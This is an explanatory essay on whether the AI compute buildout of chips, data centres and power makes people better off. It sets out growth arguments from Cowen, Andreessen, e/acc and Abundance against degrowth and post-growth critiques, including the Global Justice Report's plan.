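# Growth, degrowth and the AI compute buildout: does it make people better off?

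## What is being built, and what the two sides disagree about

The AI compute buildout is the large current investment in specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power supply that keeps them running. Compute is the industry's word for the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. Economists, environmentalists, socialists and AI researchers disagree about whether this spending improves people's lives. Much of their disagreement is older than AI, because it is about whether economic growth still improves lives in rich countries.

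People who want AI slowed or paused agree on very little else, although commentators often reduce the debate to one camp that wants to build and another that wants to stop. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a view prominent in Silicon Valley since 2022, hold that technology, and AI above all, should advance as fast as possible. They call anyone who wants a slowdown or pause a decelerationist, or "decel".

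### Inside an AI data centre

Many of the published figures on the buildout come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI's use of chips, money and power from company filings, permits and satellite images. An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, unusual mainly for how much electricity it uses in a small space. Chips that work on the same model must exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack from Nvidia, the leading chip designer, holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs) and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

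Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to a stream of water. Chillers outside the building then release the heat. Some chillers evaporate water to do this, while others blow air over refrigerated coils and reuse far more of the water. All this equipment adds to the power a data centre draws, which is roughly twice the rated power of the AI chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

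According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion, covers 875 acres, takes a few thousand workers about two years to build and needs as much electricity as the city of Seattle. The developers chose to start with on-site gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Access to power largely determines where such sites are built. Distance from users hardly matters, because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the answer takes to cross an ocean.

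The chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting it to fit the patterns in a vast body of text. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10^26 calculations, and notes that companies spend many times as much compute on experiments and dead ends as on the final run. Inference is running the finished model, and a chatbot's reply takes something like 100 trillion (10^14) calculations. On those figures, one final training run equals about a trillion replies. With a billion users, that is a thousand replies each, so a popular model's inference can soon use as much compute as its training did. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). AI agents, which carry out long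 tasks such as writing software, use much more compute than a chat does.

Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is used for things other than chatbots and agents, including biology, robotics and the recommender systems that choose what people see online. The question of whether AI compute makes people better off therefore covers both protein research and video feeds.

### How large the buildout is

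Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital expenditures in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). The investor Charles Fitzgerald, who adds up the companies' own guidance each quarter, arrives at $720–740 billion for the year and over $210 billion for the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year before (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). These totals cover all of the four companies' capital expenditures, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate what these companies spend on AI. They also leave out every other company.

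*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a narrower measure, counting only AI-related buildings, computers and networking equipment in the United States. These came to about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. With other computing infrastructure included, the share was about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. The buildout is still a small part of the economy, but it has become the leading driver of growth in American private investment.

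Some of the money buys chips, which age quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Older chips are still used for other work, but a company that wants to keep training frontier models has to keep buying new ones.

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them by the end of 2025. Chips differ a good deal in computing power, so Epoch AI prefers to count in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that could do the same arithmetic. On that count, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, when Epoch AI put the rate at roughly sixfold. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared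 with 2.6-fold for raw arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026. Agents depend on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed.

Both the supply of AI chips and their buyers are concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes with them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

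Ostrovsky estimates that AI compute drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the consumption of all data centres, including those not used for AI, at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. It projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. More spending on chips means more power use, even as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the watts drawn per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have risen at about the same rate.

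### What "better off" could mean

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting, so a loaf of bread counts but the flour the baker bought to make it does not. Economic growth is a rise in GDP after inflation, and growth per person is the relevant measure for living standards. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. They therefore count a new American data centre as investment during construction, before anyone knows whether it will be useful, and subtract the value of its imported chips.

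GDP does not count unpaid care or leisure, and it does not subtract anything for pollution. It also misses most consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. If a free chatbot saves someone an afternoon of paperwork, GDP may not change.

Both sides accept that GDP is not the same as wellbeing, but they disagree about how closely the two move together. The answer depends on how one measures wellbeing. One way is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. This lets people judge their own lives, but they get used to hardship and to comfort, and a 7 in one country or decade may not mean the same as a 7 in another.

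Economists more often look at preference satisfaction, or how far people get what they want, which they infer from what people choose and how much they would pay. Income is a good measure by this standard because money gives people more options. A weakness of this approach is that people choose things they later regret, and advertisers help shape what they want.

A third approach, based on needs or capabilities, is to list what a good life requires, such as health, shelter, education and a say in politics, and check whether people have it. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the best-known version, which looks at what a person is actually able to do and be. Critics question who should decide what goes on the list.

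The three views can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose an office worker spends two hours every evening on a video feed that an AI system has tailored to her. On the preference view, she is better off because she chose it. In a survey, she might report being no more satisfied than before. Someone working from a list of capabilities would ask how her sleep and friendships have changed.

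### Why an extra dollar counts for less

On any of these measures, an extra dollar probably does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and they commonly model utility as ln(c), the natural logarithm of a person's yearly income c. The slope of that curve is 1/c, so when income doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves.

An extra 1,000 dollars raises log income by ln(2,000/1,000), or 0.69, for someone who lives on 1,000 dollars a year. For someone on 50,000 dollars, it raises log income by ln(51,000/50,000), or 0.02, which is about 35 times less.

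Supporters and critics of growth can both cite this curve. It never goes flat: moving from $50,000 to $100,000 adds 0.69 to log income, as much as moving from $1,000 to $2,000, so an economy that grows by a steady percentage keeps adding to wellbeing at a steady rate. But the richer person needs $50,000 to gain what the poorer one gains from $1,000, which is a strong argument for caring who gets the money. In an economy of just these two people, an extra $1,000 is growth of about 2% whoever receives it, but it raises total log income by 0.69 if it goes to the poorer person and by 0.02 if it goes to the richer one.

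The logarithm is a convenient assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Economists sometimes use a curve that bends more sharply, such as utility = −1/c, which puts a ceiling on utility. On that curve, raising the income of the person on 50,000 without limit adds only as much utility as giving about 20 extra dollars to the person on 1,000. If that curve is realistic, further growth in rich countries is nearly pointless as far as private income is concerned, whereas if the logarithm is realistic, that growth still matters.

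### Two questions and four positions

Dividing the debate into two camps merges the question of whether rich economies should keep growing with the question of whether companies should build AI fast. Someone can answer yes to one and no to the other.

Those who say yes to both think that growth has done more than anything else to make human lives longer and easier, and that AI is the most promising source of further growth. They think delay also harms people, because cures and higher incomes would come too late for some.

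Advocates of degrowth mostly say no to both. They want rich countries to reduce production and resource use in a planned, democratic way, which they distinguish from a recession. They see the buildout as a large new use of energy and materials for things that few people need.

A third group favours growth but wants AI development to slow down. Its members may welcome new housing, power stations and vaccines, and many expect AI to bring great benefits. They fear that developers will build AI systems they cannot control, and some take seriously the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, known as existential risk.

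The two questions leave one more combination, fast AI in a rich economy that has stopped growing. Few people defend it, though one can imagine machines taking over the work and people taking the gain as free time. The fourth position instead comes from Marxists and other socialists, who ask who owns the machines. In their terms, AI belongs to the productive forces (the tools, materials, labour power and knowledge with which people produce things), and the problem is the relations of production, meaning who owns and controls those forces. They would develop the technology under different ownership, but they disagree about how much of it to develop.

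These distinctions matter in practice because people with opposite aims can take the same side. A degrowth advocate, a researcher who fears AI could cause human extinction and a homeowner worried about the electricity bill might all vote against the same data centre or back the same national moratorium, but they would probably disagree about a new car factory.

### From compute to better lives

The argument for building more compute requires several things to be true. More compute must lead to more capable or cheaper AI, and that AI must raise output or improve services in ways that make lives better. People must also share the gains fairly enough, and the environmental cost must stay tolerable. The argument fails if any of these conditions fails completely, but the benefit is only smaller if one holds weakly. Supporters can add that they do not need to be certain of every condition if the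 possible gains are large enough.

The step from more compute to better AI looks the best supported. Developers have used far more compute for each generation of models, and the models have become far more capable. But better software also lets companies get the same performance from less hardware, so some of the progress would come even with fewer new data centers. People who want AI slowed mostly accept that more compute makes AI more capable, and that is what worries them.

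It is harder to say whether capable AI raises output. By Ostrovsky's account, ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, and the IEA sees initial signs of higher productivity in some sectors. Customers find AI worth paying for, but revenue figures don't separate spending that produces something new from spending that just moves sales from one company to another, for example in advertising.

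Degrowth advocates press hardest on whether more output improves people's lives. The answer depends mostly on how well-being is measured and how much extra income adds to it as people get richer. On how widely the gains are shared, critics can point to how few companies and countries hold the compute. Defenders can answer that people can benefit from chips they don't own, since over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots. The environmental dispute is about emissions, water and materials, and whether efficiency can keep up with demand.

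Even if every step holds, $720 billion might do more good if spent on clinics or power grids, and on the logarithmic curve it would do far more if given to the very poor. Supporters reply that this is the wrong comparison, because the money belongs to companies that would otherwise have returned much of it to shareholders or put it into other commercial projects. That is a fair reply to someone who only wants to stop the building, but it is weaker against a proposal to tax it.

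## The case for growth and for building more compute

Supporters of growth begin their case with the long-run effects of compounding. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles its income in about 35 years and multiplies it by about 7.2 in a century (1.02^100). At 1% a year, income takes about 70 years to double and multiplies by only about 2.7 in a century. Few voters would notice the difference between those rates in any one year, but if two economies start with the same income, the faster-growing one is about 2.7 times as rich as the other after a century.

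The American economist Tyler Cowen wrote *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), probably the best-known recent moral defense of growth. In Cato Unbound (2019), he writes that South Korea was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s. He also writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living.

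### Cowen's argument

Nearly every policy helps some people and harms others, and philosophers have no agreed way of weighing the gains against the losses. Cowen argues that the comparison is easy when one society is much richer than another. Almost everyone would rather live in Denmark today than in Denmark in 1930 or Burkina Faso today. If life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, it makes sense to choose the policies that produce the highest sustainable rate of growth, because they lead to such a society.

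His measure of wealth, "Wealth Plus", goes beyond GDP to count leisure and consider whether the environment can sustain what the economy is doing. He also says some human rights are absolute, so governments may not violate them even for the sake of growth. But he does not specify these rights, and calls the concept "a kind of placeholder". One therefore cannot tell from his theory whether a town has a right to keep out a data centre or only a preference to be weighed against growth.

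A critic writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people will never agree on what belongs in Wealth Plus, citing Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no voting rule meeting a few reasonable conditions can always turn individual preferences into a consistent social ranking. Cowen can fairly reply that he only needs agreement about very large differences, and that the theorem is no obstacle where everyone ranks the options the same way. But agreeing about Denmark in 1930 does not settle how much leisure or clean air to give up for an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth, and most real policy choices are closer to that kind of trade-off.

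Cowen would leave most of the economy to markets and have the government supply public goods and protect the environment. He supports redistribution that raises growth, such as programmes against malnutrition, and opposes redistribution that slows it, for example by reducing benefits as people earn more, which gives them less reason to work. Joshua Kim, a critic in the exchange around Cato Unbound's *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments* (2019), doubts that social spending today slows growth much, and asks those who think it does to show it.

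### Why the argument depends on time discounting

Most of the gains from faster growth go to people who are not yet born, so Cowen has to show that those people count. Pure time discounting means giving wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later. At a pure discount rate of δ a year, a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1+δ)^t as much as the same benefit today. Pain a century from now therefore counts for a little over a third as much as the same pain today if δ is 1%, and about a twentieth if δ is 3%. At the 3% rate, the seven-fold income of 2126 hardly matters to a decision in 2026.

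Cowen agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit that when a pain occurs has no moral importance in itself. He does not insist that the discount rate on future well-being be exactly zero in all circumstances, as long as the chance of a much better future has decisive weight in present choices. He also accepts that companies should discount money. A dollar today can earn interest, and a future dollar may go to someone richer who needs it less, but neither reason implies that the future person matters less.

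Robin Hanson, reviewing *Stubborn Attachments*, answers that most people's actions show little concern for the distant future, and that this attitude can be part of a consistent set of moral preferences. This suggests that Cowen will persuade mainly those who already share his premise, though it does not refute him, because people can fail to do what they ought to do.

A harder problem is that the premise supports other conclusions just as well. If distance in time is morally irrelevant, distance in space presumably is too, and then the logarithmic curve seems to imply that rich people should give most of their money to poor people now. Agnes Callard, another of the Cato Unbound critics, reads Cowen as engaging with this utilitarian argument for radical redistribution. He answers that growth will do more for the poor in the long run, an empirical claim that depends on how much redistribution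 slows growth. Over extremely long periods, the same premise makes avoiding human extinction more important than growing faster. Cowen conceded this in a discussion at the Foresight Institute, where he said that his model works best on more modest timescales. People who want to slow AI start from much the same premise and question why it should be limited to those timescales.

Diminishing marginal utility is also a problem for Cowen's argument. He grants that a utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more wealth past some threshold of comfort. He thinks the stronger reasons come from other values, such as creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces, which he expects richer societies to have more of. His argument is therefore much weaker for a reader who values only happiness.

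He acknowledges two further weak points. Progress may tend to reverse, in which case the benefits would not endure. Growth that is good for humans may also be bad for animals, given factory farming and the loss of wild land.

### Does GDP track welfare?

Cowen doesn't put a number on Wealth Plus, but the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow have built an index that measures part of it by combining consumption, life expectancy, leisure and inequality. They imagine someone who will live as a randomly chosen person in some country, and ask what fraction of American consumption would make life as a random person in the United States equally good. If the answer is 0.85, that country's welfare is 85% of the American level. A country scores higher if its people live longer, work less or share consumption more equally. Inequality lowers the score because extra consumption benefits the rich less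 than the poor, so the chance of being rich does not make up for the chance of being poor.

Across a broad range of countries, Jones and Klenow's welfare index has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person. Supporters of growth can reasonably cite this against the complaint that GDP measures nothing that matters. But the correlation is so high partly because the gap between the richest and poorest countries is enormous, which makes other differences look small. Among the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow examined most closely, the median gap between the two measures was still about 35%. Western Europe had 67% of American income per person but about 85% of American welfare, because its people lived longer, had more leisure and were less unequal. Most poor countries were further behind the United States on welfare than on income.

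A very poor country that becomes rich will almost certainly be better off, while a rich country may gain as much from longer lives or shorter working hours as from higher output. The index also leaves out environmental damage, which Cowen wants to include.

### How the case is carried over to AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says technology is the only one that can last, because populations are falling in developed countries and the use of natural resources has "sharp limits". In his view, AI adds to the intelligence that produces technology, and carrying out the resulting ideas takes energy. He wants intelligence and energy to grow in a feedback loop until most goods cost almost nothing. He would raise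 everyone's energy use to the rich world's level and then multiply it a thousandfold, using nuclear fission and later fusion.

He also argues that slowing AI leads to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Other advocates are more cautious, and say that AI's effects over the next few decades, such as faster medical progress and higher incomes, are the only ones anyone can predict well enough to act on. Their argument doesn't depend on a view about discounting, because it concerns people alive today.

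Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the founding texts of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. It claims that the laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that capture more energy and use it up. It describes life as one such arrangement, says that intelligence makes life better at this, and counts capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow. It then cites a theorem from evolutionary biology, that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. It concludes that regulators should leave markets free to try many things, since no central planner can model so complex a system.

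The evolutionary analogy gives some support to experiment and competition. The thermodynamic part gives them much less, because we can't infer what is good from the direction in which matter tends to move. One reader made this objection in a comment on the notes, imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. According to the notes, e/acc also involves no special loyalty to biological life, so someone could accept all of it and still expect machines to replace people. Andreessen calls himself an accelerationist too, but he insists that the machines work for humans, so only his version is an argument that compute makes people better off.

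The American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, writing from the political left, express a similar hope. In *Abundance* (2025) they argue that well-meant rules keep the United States from building enough housing, transport and clean energy. The book opens by imagining a future in which AI has made people so productive that most finish a week's work in a few days without losing pay. In this future, AI's "profits are shared" because it draws on humanity's collective knowledge. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, quotes this passage in its criticism of the book.

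A more nationalist version comes from the American Compute Project, a campaign that wants the United States to treat computing infrastructure as national development. *Toward a New Developmentalist Politics*, an essay by the campaign's founder, addresses conservatives who have turned against growth. It blames slow growth on an ageing workforce and on rules that restrict land use and nuclear power, and presents AI as the solution. Data centres also give construction workers a direct share in a computing boom, which earlier software booms did not. But because data centres need physical sites, local opponents can stop them. The essay cites an estimate that opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of planned projects.

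These writers agree that too many people can veto a building project, but they differ on what should happen once the vetoes are gone. Andreessen and the e/acc writers trust markets and think central planning is hopeless. Klein and Thompson want the government to invest and build as well as remove obstacles. The American Compute Project looks to politics to clear the way for private companies. Cowen is closer to Andreessen, but wants governments to pay for public goods and protect the environment. A market enthusiast may therefore oppose the public power lines that an abundance liberal thinks the buildout needs.

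James Pethokoukis, a commentator who writes for a pro-growth readership, believes that professional activists use data centres to attack material progress itself, though he grants that ordinary residents worry about power, land and water (*AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, 2026). Some critics do openly reject further growth in rich countries. But the charge doesn't apply to people who want more housing and more medicine and who fear this technology in particular.

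### Growth rates and one-off gains

One can accept everything Cowen says about growth without accepting that more compute is the way to get it. The gains from compounding are largest when something raises the growth rate permanently. A technology that gives the economy a one-time 5% rise in productivity has only a level effect, meaning that income rises but then grows no faster than before. The table compares such a gain with a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 2.1%, starting from an income of 1.

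| Years from now | 2% growth | 2% growth after a one-off 5% gain | 2.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 7.24 | 7.61 | 7.99 |
| 200 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 63.8 |

The one-off gain is better for about fifty years, and the tiny rise in the growth rate is better from then on. Which is worth more overall depends on the pure discount rate, δ. On the logarithmic curve, the one-off gain raises log income by about 0.049 in every year, which comes to 0.049/δ when discounted and summed over all future years. The faster growth raises it by about 0.001 × t in year t, which sums to 0.001/δ². These totals are equal when δ is about 2%. The one-off gain is worth more at higher discount rates, and the faster growth is worth more at lower ones, such as Cowen's.

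It is hard to tell early on whether AI is raising output once or permanently raising the growth rate. If companies take ten years to adopt a technology that raises output by 5%, measured growth is about half a percentage point higher for those ten years and then falls back. A permanent increase in growth of the same size would produce the same early figures. Spending on data centres is even weaker evidence of a lasting gain. The American Compute Project cites a Harvard analysis which found that this spending accounted for most American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending levelled off, even at a very high level, that contribution would disappear, and any lasting benefit would have to come from the use of the data centres.

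This is why it matters whether AI can speed up research itself. In a standard model that Jones developed in the 1990s, the growth rate of technology equals research effort divided by the difficulty of finding new ideas, and the difficulty rises as researchers use up the easier ones. If a country doubles its research effort once, growth jumps, then falls back to its old rate as new ideas get harder to find, though the country keeps the better technology. For growth to stay higher, research effort must grow at a permanently higher rate. Human researchers cannot sustain that indefinitely, because their number cannot grow faster than the population for ever.

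AI could remove that ceiling. If AI systems can do the research, then research effort depends on the number of chips, and an economy can make more chips as it gets richer. New ideas raise output, some of that output buys more compute, and the added compute produces more ideas. Growth keeps accelerating if each round adds more research effort than is needed to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Otherwise the boost to growth fades, leaving only a higher level of output. Andreessen invokes this loop when he cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which technological advances feed on themselves. Calling it a law assumes that each round adds enough research effort, which may not be true.

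Slow stages of research could break the loop. If experiments and clinical trials take half the time in some field and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research there goes only twice as fast. Progress in one field often depends on other industries too. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed large plants for liquefying helium, among other things. Some advocates conclude that general-purpose AI agents will do more for health than specialised medical AI, because agents could also help build the supporting industries. That is plausible, but it also means the benefits may take decades to arrive.

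The compounding argument is very strong against stopping AI for good but much weaker against a short delay, so it gives less support to building as fast as possible. Suppose AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 3%, and a pause delays this by two years. Income then stays about 2% lower than it would have been in every later year. That loss is real, and it is worse for people who die during the wait, but it is many times smaller than the loss from never getting the faster growth.

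Advocates can reply that temporary obstacles tend to become permanent. Andreessen cites nuclear power. President Nixon called in 1973 for a thousand plants by 2000, but the United States never built them. The example shows that a society can abandon a technology for decades, although rising costs were a large part of the reason, along with regulation.

Cowen thinks economists know fairly well what damages growth but much less about what raises it. An advocate might back the growth policy most likely to work while giving it only a 2% chance of being right. Cowen's safest recommendation for the distant future is good institutions, which should help whatever happens. Someone who accepts his view could support the buildout, but could equally put the effort into schools, courts or basic science.

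### Objections to the growth case

GDP can rise while people lose things they need. In *Degrowth*, a reply to the economist Branko Milanovic, the leading degrowth advocate Jason Hickel imagines that Britain privatises its National Health Service. GDP would rise because people would pay for treatment, but fewer would get it. Rent controls might do the opposite, lowering GDP while making housing easier to afford. These examples concern particular policies, so a high correlation between GDP and welfare across countries does not refute them. Growth advocates would dispute the housing example, since controlled rents can discourage building. Cowen can accept the general point, because privatisation that leaves people sicker would not raise Wealth Plus. But anyone who argues this way can no longer cite a rise in GDP as proof that the buildout is making people better off, and has to look at what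 the compute is used for.

Markets also respond to what people can pay, which can differ from what they need. A person with $50,000 a year can easily outbid someone with $1,000 for an hour of compute, even if the poorer person would benefit far more from it. Andreessen replies that technology makes things cheaper, and that a fall in price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. He cites Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and says the same of browsers, smartphones and chatbots. He has a point about chatbots, since many people use free ones. His reply works less well for housing, where land is scarce, or for care that people want from another person. Cheaper AI may therefore leave a poor household's largest expenses as high as before.

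Andreessen's strongest evidence that gains spread is economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of new technology capture only about 2% of its value, while the other 98% goes to society. If that holds for AI, arguments about the wealth of a few technology companies are mostly irrelevant. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business over the second half of the twentieth century, and an industry in which one company makes nearly all the leading chips could differ. It also doesn't show how society divides the 98%, so customers could gain a lot while people whose jobs disappear lose heavily.

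On jobs, Andreessen relies on two textbook ideas. The first is that wages follow workers' productivity, so technology that raises productivity raises wages. The second is comparative advantage, which he takes to mean that people will always have something worth trading, even if machines are better at everything. But wages depend on what one more worker adds, and this can fall while total output rises if machines replace workers instead of helping them. Comparative advantage implies that people can find some work, but not that it will pay well. If an AI agent does a job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person $20 to do it. Andreessen can answer that people have made such predictions for 300 years while wages kept rising. That is good evidence about past machines, but AI may differ. He adds that markets create the wealth that pays for social programmes, though he rejects a universal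 basic income.

Klein and Thompson avoid part of this difficulty because they imagine a future in which the profits are shared. The Revolving Door Project objects that they skip the steps needed to get there. That seems right to me as far as it goes, since companies do not share profits just because their models learned from everyone's writing.

Defenders of the book can reply that taxing those profits is an ordinary political choice, and that the profits have to exist before they can be taxed.

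Andreessen also credits markets with lifting most of humanity out of poverty, which historians dispute. Dylan Sullivan and Hickel used data on wages, heights and mortality to argue that the spread of capitalism from about 1500 made most people's lives worse. In *More on Degrowth*, the economic historian Mark Koyama (2026) calls their work an effective polemic but not serious scholarship. He defends the usual account, in which about 90% of people lived in extreme poverty before 1800 and capitalism then lifted the majority out of it. The dispute is mostly about who deserves credit for growth, and it affects Andreessen's case for free markets more than Cowen's case for being rich.

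Degrowth advocates object to the goal of growth itself. Mike Packard, a former data scientist with the US Forest Service, answers Klein and Thompson in *Rejecting the rejection of degrowth* (Resilience, 2026). He thinks they mainly believe that growth is good and that its limits are artificial, created by bad rules on housing, immigration and the environment. He notes that they spend only about two pages dismissing degrowth, which holds that people ultimately live better with less, within limits they set for themselves. An earlier Resilience essay (2025) argues more bluntly, on physical grounds, that a billion new electric cars would lead to ecological collapse even if their lithium were Fair Trade.

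Growth advocates make a stronger case when they accept that limits exist. Andreessen agrees that natural resources are limited, and expects growth to come from using them more cleverly. A vaccine or a better algorithm, for example, can be very valuable and use very little material. The ecosocialist Emilio Santiago Muíño makes part of the same argument without relying on the free market. His *Outgrowing Degrowth* (Santiago, 2026) argues that advances in renewable energy and agriculture could bring abundance within the planet's limits, and criticizes degrowth for offering people no material future to hope for. The argument is weaker for the compute buildout than for vaccines, because Andreessen's plan also calls for a thousandfold increase in energy use, and better technology would have to keep the damage from rising with it.

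## The case for degrowth and for limiting compute

Degrowth advocates doubt that better technology can hold down environmental damage while rich economies keep growing, so they want those economies to produce less. The idea got its name, *décroissance*, in France in the early 2000s. Timothée Parrique, an economist at the University of Lausanne, is one of its most active defenders. His *A response to the World Inequality Lab* (2026) defines degrowth as a "downscaling of production and consumption to reduce ecological footprints" that is democratically planned and fairly shared, and that keeps people's wellbeing secure.

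The cuts would apply to rich countries, while poor countries would keep growing. Rich countries would shrink what they judge less necessary, such as short flights, much of their meat production and most military spending, and expand health care, schools and public transport. If these services are free to everyone, households need less income to live well. Shorter working hours would spread the remaining work among more people, and taxes on high incomes and large fortunes would help pay for the services.

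Jason Hickel distinguishes degrowth from recession, though both reduce production and critics often equate them. He says degrowth would be planned and selective, and designed to avoid austerity, unemployment and wider inequality. Parrique adds that recessions hurt because they happen in economies that depend on growth, and that degrowth would change the institutions that create this dependence as production fell.

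Other writers stress different parts of the idea. Giorgos Kallis, an ecological economist, wants societies to choose their own limits and hopes for "frugal abundance", with modest private consumption and generous shared goods. The historian Matthias Schmelzer writes about the "hegemony of growth", a phrase Parrique borrows in *A response to the Financial Times* for the habit of treating growth as a goal that needs no defence. *A call for psychological and behavioural science on degrowth* (Krpan, Basso and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Hickel and Kallis, refers to reducing "unnecessary" production and consumption. People will disagree about whether a chatbot is necessary, and advocates say they should settle it by democratic debate rather than by who can pay.

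The principle behind the cuts is sufficiency, which means having enough but not too much. Environmental damage equals the amount of an activity times the damage per unit. Efficiency lowers the damage per unit, and sufficiency lowers the amount. If each AI calculation takes half the energy but companies run three times as many, energy use still rises by half. Advocates expect this to happen often because efficiency makes things cheaper and people then use more of them, which is called the rebound effect.

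### Three premises

Degrowth belongs to a wider family of views, called post-growth, that reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three claims on which post-growth research rests: that production is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, that extra income does little for people once they have enough, and that growth in rich countries is slowing anyway. Different post-growth conclusions depend on different claims among these three.

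| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Rich countries should prepare their institutions for little or no growth | Growth is slowing |
| Rich countries should stop treating growth as a goal in itself | Extra income adds little |
| Rich countries should produce less, even if living standards suffer | GDP is tied to energy and materials |
| Rich countries can produce less and live as well or better | Both the claim about resources and the claim about income |
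| Companies should build fewer data centres | None of the three in general; only that these data centres do more harm than good |

Degrowth, as its advocates describe it, is the fourth of these conclusions. Cutting production is a sacrifice if production damages the planet but extra income still improves lives. If extra income adds little but clean growth is possible, growth is unimportant, and nobody needs to reverse it.

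Even if both claims hold, losing income may be painful for people whose wellbeing rose little when they gained it, because they take on mortgages and governments promise pensions based on that income. On the logarithmic curve, a 35% fall in income lowers the wellbeing of someone on $50,000 as much as that of someone on $1,000. Universal services are meant to reduce this harm by covering part of what the lost income paid for.

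The claim that growth is slowing gives the least support to planned cuts, because a country can adapt to slow growth without wanting less of it. The economist Wim Naudé titled his 2023 paper on the subject *We Already Live in a Degrowth World, and We Do Not Like It*. The slowdown claim is also the most vulnerable to AI. If AI speeds up growth, the claim becomes false, and the link between production and resources becomes far more important.

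### The Global Justice Report

Two reports published in 2026 brought these ideas to a much larger audience. *The Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to 2100 for combining equality with a habitable planet. The team of 45 works with the World Inequality Lab. The French economist Thomas Piketty, who co-directs the lab, is one of the report's coordinators.

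Under the Global Justice Project's plan, national income per person would converge on €60,000 a year in every country, about 9% above today's average for North America and Oceania. According to the team, this would require income per person to grow by 0 to 0.5% a year in the richest regions and 3 to 4% in the poorest. A wealth tax would reach 20% a year for billionaires, and a global income tax would have a top rate of 90%. An international fund would spend about 10% of world GDP a year until 2060, compared with less than 0.4% now for development aid and the main international organisations.

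Under the plan in the Global Justice Project's *Chapter 1. Defining the Target*, working hours would fall from about 2,100 a year per worker to 1,000. The plan assumes that output per hour in rich regions rises by 0.8 to 0.9% a year and that people take much of the gain as free time. Worldwide, 44% of productivity gains would go into shorter hours, compared with 32% since 1800 and 40% between 1860 and 1980. The plan therefore depends on labour-saving technology, and an advocate of AI could fairly argue that AI would provide some of it.

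Moving away from material goods is a harder change. Food, housing, manufacturing, energy and transport made up 53% of world spending in both 1970 and 2025, measured at constant relative prices. The plan requires that share to fall to 35% by 2100. The Project concludes that markets will not bring this about and that a tax might have to reach 200 to 300% to do so, so it relies mainly on public health care and education. Norway and Sweden already devote 30 to 35% of working hours to those two sectors, and the plan requires 43% everywhere.

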